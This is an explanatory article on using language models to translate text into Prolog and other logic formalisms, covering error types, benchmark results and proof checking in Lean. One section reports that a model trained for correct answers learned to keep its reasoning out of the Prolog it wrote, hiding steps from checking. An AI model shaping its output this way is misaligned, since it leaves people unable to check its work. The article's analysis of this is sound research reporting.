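In the 1970s and 1980s, companies and laboratories built *expert systems*, programs such as XCON that applied hundreds or thousands of rules from specialists. A *knowledge engineer* interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and turned the answers into rules. Specialists often could not state the rules they followed, and engineers discovered many exceptions only when the program got a case wrong. The engineer also had to use one name for each relation, because the program would not match `buys` with `purchases`. Researchers called this slow and expensive stage the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

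Rules are still hard to obtain for some problems. Haurel's *Extracting problem-solving knowledge from LLMs with reasoning abilities* describes a company that wants to recognise soft skills from a text about how a manager handled, say, an angry customer. No document lists the rules for this, there is no large collection of solved cases, and qualified experts are hard to find. Haurel proposes getting the rules from a language model instead. In a first test, Haurel asked four small models to write their reasoning about one medical question in Prolog, ten times each. On a syntax score from 0 to 1, the best model averaged 0.36. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 left its reasoning blank every time.

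### What a language model contributes

Colmerauer's group turned French sentences into clauses in 1972, but they wrote the grammar by hand, so their program could handle only the kinds of sentence they had foreseen. A language model can handle far more. For example, it can translate "buys", "purchases" and "picked up a new" into the same relation, and it can interpret phrases such as "on the young side".

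A language model has background knowledge it can use when translating text into rules. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, give the example of a text that mentions people like Mark who love barbecue, followed by a question about whether Mark is human. Any reader can answer, but an exact solver can't, because "Mark is human" is not among the premises. A model that translates the text can add the missing premise as a clause in the program, where a person can find it and reject it.

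### From text to program and back

*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of a problem into a formal language. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, include correctness in the definition, so a translation that runs but changes the meaning has failed. Suppose the text is: "Members may enter the club, and so may a guest if a member accompanies them. Tom is a member. Ana is a guest and has come with Tom. May Ana enter?" A typical system goes through these steps:

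1. The software sends the model the text, along with instructions and an example of a finished translation.
2. The model writes a program and the query `?- enter(ana).`

```
enter(X) :- member(X).
enter(X) :- guest(X), accompanies(Y,X), member(Y).
member(tom).
guest(ana).
accompany(tom,ana).
```

3. The software runs the program. SWI-Prolog stops with an error, because nothing defines `accompanies`.
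4. The software sends the error message back to the model, which changes the last fact to `accompanies(tom,ana).`
5. The software runs the program again. Prolog returns "true", and the software reports that Ana may enter.

Logic-LM, a system from 2023, has a translation module, a choice of four solvers, a module that puts the result back into words, and an optional module that sends error messages back to the model (Beiser and Penz, *Making LLMs Reason?*, 2025). The optional module can help only when there is an error message.

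### A wrong program that runs

Now suppose the text is: "Only members may enter. Tom is a member. Sue may enter. Raj is not a member." A model might write:

```
enter(X) :- member(X).
member(tom).
enter(sue).
```

The rule has the arrow the wrong way round. It means that every member may enter, whereas the sentence means that everyone who may enter is a member, which is `member(X) :- enter(X).` The program runs without an error or a warning and gives these answers:

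| Query | Wrong program | What the text implies |
|---|---|---|
| `?- enter(tom).` | true | Unknown. Tom may also have to pay a fee, for example. |
| `?- member(sue).` | false | Yes, because only members may enter. |
| `?- enter(raj).` | false | No, because Raj is not a member. |

The third answer is right, so someone who tested only a non-member would not notice the mistake. A proof tree doesn't show it either, because `enter(tom)` does follow from the clauses.

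The sentence "only members may enter" is also ambiguous. On a club door, it usually also implies that every member may enter, so a faithful translation might need two rules: anyone who may enter is a member, and any member may enter. In plain Prolog, the two rules together make `?- enter(raj).` loop, because each one calls the other. The wording alone doesn't show which reading the author meant, so someone has to decide.

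### Errors with and without a message

Lam and colleagues measured how often each kind of failure happens. They had four language models translate logic problems for three solvers, Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. Prover9 is a theorem prover for *first-order logic*, the general logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Pyke is a rule engine that, like Prolog, chains from facts and rules. The models saw one worked example and had no chance to repair a faulty translation. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

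| Solver | Ran, right answer | Ran, wrong answer | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 73.5% | 0.8% | 25.7% |
| Prover9 | 93.4% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Pyke | 85.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% |

Pyke accepted nearly every translation and gave by far the most wrong answers. A repair step could work on the quarter of Z3 translations that failed to run, but not on the 14% of Pyke's answers that were wrong, since those produced no error message. Some of these errors may come from the engine rather than the translation, since Pyke did better on problems that treat missing facts as false (87.0%) than on those that treat them as unknown (79.2%). Pyke's total leaves out the 200 hardest problems, which it can't express.

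Trivial syntax errors can stop most translations from running. When Lam and colleagues reran an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, the share of translations that ran fell from 99% to 20% because the model kept leaving out a closing bracket. Such errors are at least easy to find. Beiser and colleagues list others, such as unbalanced parentheses and `-not p1(wren)`, which combines the two negations of answer set programming in a way the language doesn't allow.

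Some translation mistakes produce an error message in one solver but not in another. For example, a translation may use the same name with one argument in one place and two in another, as in `p14(X)` and `p14(X,Y)`. Prover9 rejects this. Prolog treats them as two separate relations, so if the program defines both, it runs but fails to connect them. Similarly, a model may write "jompus" in one line and "jompuses" in another, which Prolog treats as different names. Soft unification could match the two, but it would make matching inexact everywhere else.

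Ordinary writing makes errors of meaning more likely. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts in natural English, the best combination, GPT-4o with Prover9, scored 66.5%. In one error, GPT-4o split "Eastern wild turkey" into two properties, being Eastern and being a wild turkey.

### The first systems

Early results strongly favored translation. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) collects them for ProofWriter, a set of problems with facts and rules in simple English. With GPT-4, two systems from 2023 beat a written chain of thought, Logic-LM by 11.6 percentage points and LINC by 26. LINC translated each problem into first-order logic several times, ran a theorem prover on each version and took a majority vote.

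In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) prompted a language model to write Prolog programs and to reason in the comments as it wrote, so that it could work out what the problem left unstated. If a program failed to run, the software prompted the model for another, up to a limit, and accepted the answer from the first program that ran.

One of their problems asks for a four-digit number. The digits get smaller from left to right and add up to 20, the last digit is odd, one digit is four times another, and the middle two differ by more than 3. Reasoning in English, GPT-4 answered 9731, on the grounds that 3 is four times 1. In Prolog it only had to state the conditions, for example:

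```
Digit1 + Digit2 + Digit3 + Digit4 #= 20,
Digit4 #> Digit3,
```

The sign `#=` comes from a library for solving equations and, unlike `is`, works when the values are still unknown. GPT-4 also added the condition that the first digit can't be 0, which isn't in the puzzle. Prolog then searched the possibilities and found 9821, the only number that fits.

*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) reports that Prolog raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from 57.1% to 80.4%. GPT-4 had much less room to improve and rose from 92.0% to 95.2%.

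### A controlled comparison

Wang and colleagues tested whether translation still helps newer models. They gave each model one attempt in each condition, with no repairs and no voting. In one condition, the model reasoned in English and answered. In the other, it wrote formulas, a fixed program converted them into a solver's notation, and the solver ran once. If the solver rejected the formulas, the software guessed. The solver was SWI-Prolog for the ProofWriter problems and either Z3 or a constraint solver for the others.

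On three standard problem sets, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model gained almost nothing. Averaged over the three sets, the solver changed their scores by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. All four scored 100% on PrOntoQA either way. The proofs in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA have at most five steps, so the researchers generated longer ones, with this accuracy:

| Steps in the proof | Chain of thought | With a solver |
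|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The solver's advantage also grew with the number of rules. It was about 2 percentage points in the fifth or so of problems with the fewest rules, and about 11 in problems with 12 or more (75.7% against 65.1%).

The solver's steps are sound at any length, so the drop from 96.0% to 73.7% must come from the translation. A longer proof usually needs more premises, and the model has to name every relation consistently in all of them. In the longest problems, accuracy with the solver was 98.3% when the right answer was "undetermined", but 58.3% when it was "true" and 56.5% when it was "false". As in the PROLONG test, losing one premise makes a provable statement look unprovable, and so does giving one relation two names. Chains of thought showed the same pattern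 more strongly, with accuracies of 94.1%, 42.7% and 29.4% respectively.

Translating a problem into rules for a solver can also be less accurate than chain-of-thought reasoning. This table gives accuracy with chain of thought and then with a solver. LogicalDeduction is a set of puzzles about putting objects in order.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.6% |
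| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

GPT-5-nano could solve the problems in English but often failed when it had to translate them into formulas. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 almost never wrote formulas that the solver accepted, because they ignored the instructions and tried to solve the problems directly. A solver helped most when the model could write correct formulas but still made mistakes in reasoning, as Qwen3-32B did.

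A panel of four language models attributed 76% of GPT-5's 169 wrong answers in English to bad inferences and 18% to invented premises. Background knowledge can cause either kind of mistake. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out that Bob is green and concluded that he isn't white, since people in such puzzles usually have one colour. The premises allowed him to be both, so the right answer was "unknown".

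The results on long proofs have some weaknesses. A program generated the problems from formulas and a language model put them into English, which may make them easy to turn back into formulas. Wang and colleagues therefore call the solver's lead an upper bound. The results may also understate the lead, because they discarded problems on which a language model's answer in English disagreed with the solver's, and this probably removed some of the problems that are hardest to solve in English. Allowing only one attempt may also put the solver at a disadvantage, since a real system can send error messages back. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

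### The notation matters

Beiser and colleagues found that language models' accuracy on logic problems depends on the notation they translate the problems into, even though the notation doesn't change the correct answer. They had seven models translate PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems into four notations, with eight styles of prompt for each. Average accuracy was 65.3% for standard first-order logic, 60.4% for a version of it used by a Python library, 53.9% for answer set programming and 45.8% for Pyke. The same theorem prover, Prover9, was used for the top two notations, and the gap between them could be due to chance, but the gap between first-order logic and Pyke is too large for that.

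No notation was best for every model. Llama-8B scored 6.8% with answer set programming and 54.9% with the Python library's notation, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with answer set programming, at 88.8%. Lam and colleagues found that results also varied with the solver. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 86.1% of their problems with Z3 and 63.8% with Prover9. Beiser and colleagues suspect that models do well in notations that appeared often in their training data. They didn't test Prolog, but its syntax is very similar to that of answer set programming.

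Names matter as well. To Prolog, `wumpus` and `p1` are equally good names. Beiser and Penz had GPT-4o-mini translate PrOntoQA problems into answer set programming, and changed only the worked example in the prompt:

| Worked example in the prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Relations called `p1`, `p2`, `p3` | 42.4% |
| Relations with names from the text | 70.4% |
| The same, marked as program code | 81.2% |
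| The same, with comments that quote the text | 95.6% |

The comments helped mainly by making the programs' answers more accurate. With the empty names, 86% of the programs ran, but only about half of those gave the right answer, which is what guessing would achieve. With comments, 97% ran and nearly all of those gave the right answer.

### A model that learned to avoid Prolog

Training can lead a language model to leave its reasoning out of the Prolog programs it writes. Mellgren and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to answer word problems like those in GSM8K by writing Prolog, rewarding right answers and the correct format. The most accurate version solved 89.9% of 375 test problems, but it reasoned in English and used Prolog only for the last calculation.

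Take an invented problem in which a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and sells 10 of them. A model of this kind works out in English that there are 36 eggs and then writes:

```
solve(X) :- {X = 36 - 10}.
```

A program that contained the reasoning would be more like this:

```
boxes(3).
eggs_per_box(12).
sold(10).
solve(X) :- boxes(B), eggs_per_box(E), sold(S), {X = B*E - S}.
```

If the model had multiplied wrongly, Prolog would have subtracted 10 from the wrong number without reporting an error. In the longer program, Prolog does the multiplication, and a reader can check each number against the text.

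Mellgren and colleagues counted a program as structurally valid if it defined at least one relation besides `solve` and contained at least one equation in braces. They tried other prompts and rewards to encourage such programs. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem.

| Prompt | Reward | Right answers | Structurally valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout | Right answer and format | 89.9% | 1.6% |
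| Every number must be a named fact | Right answer and format | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| Model reviews its own reasoning | Also rewards program structure | 87.7% | 91.5% |

They conclude that a model has to give up accuracy to produce programs that people can check. The loss may be small, since it is only eight problems out of 375 in the third row. It was larger with a single attempt, when the third version solved 72.0% of the problems and the first solved 85.3%. Structural validity is also a weak test, because a program can pass it and still leave out most of the reasoning.

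### Models that search and programs that check

A language model can also search for a proof and have an exact program check it, instead of writing premises for the program to reason from. Lean is a widely used language for this. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows by a fixed set of rules. The short Prolog program `prove` checked finished proof trees in the same way, but Lean can express nearly all of modern mathematics.

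If a language model mistranslates a premise, the solver reasons from the mistranslation and may return a wrong answer. When a model writes a proof in Lean, by contrast, Lean rejects any wrong step and the model tries again. The model can fail thousands of times without making the finished proof any less certain.

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reports that more than 175,000 modules of that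 proof passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

Programmers can use the same method to show that software has no errors of a certain kind. This used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

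### Whether the statement says what its author meant

A checker establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. It can't establish that the statement expresses what its author had in mind. In Lean, Fermat's Last Theorem could read:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Here ℕ means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the conditions require a, b and c to be positive and n to be greater than 2. Suppose the author typed `c < 0` instead of `0 < c`. No number in ℕ is below 0, so the statement would cover no cases and would therefore be true. Lean would accept a one-line proof. A second verifier protects against a bug in the first, but it would accept the same proof.

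Software specifications can also omit a necessary requirement. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return an ordered list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Kowalski's definition of sorting avoids this by also requiring the result to be a permutation of the original list.

A correct specification may also cover less than a user assumes. For example, one result in Anthropic's software project shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result doesn't cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or wrong outputs that don't cause a crash.

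To check that Fermat's Last Theorem has been translated correctly, a person has to read only two lines and the definitions behind them, however long the proof is. But when a model translates a handbook into Prolog, every clause is a premise, and a mistake in any of them can produce a false answer, so a person has to check them all. If the handbook became as many rules as XCON had, that would mean comparing 6,200 clauses with the original text. A second language model can help, but it can also misread a sentence like "only members may enter."
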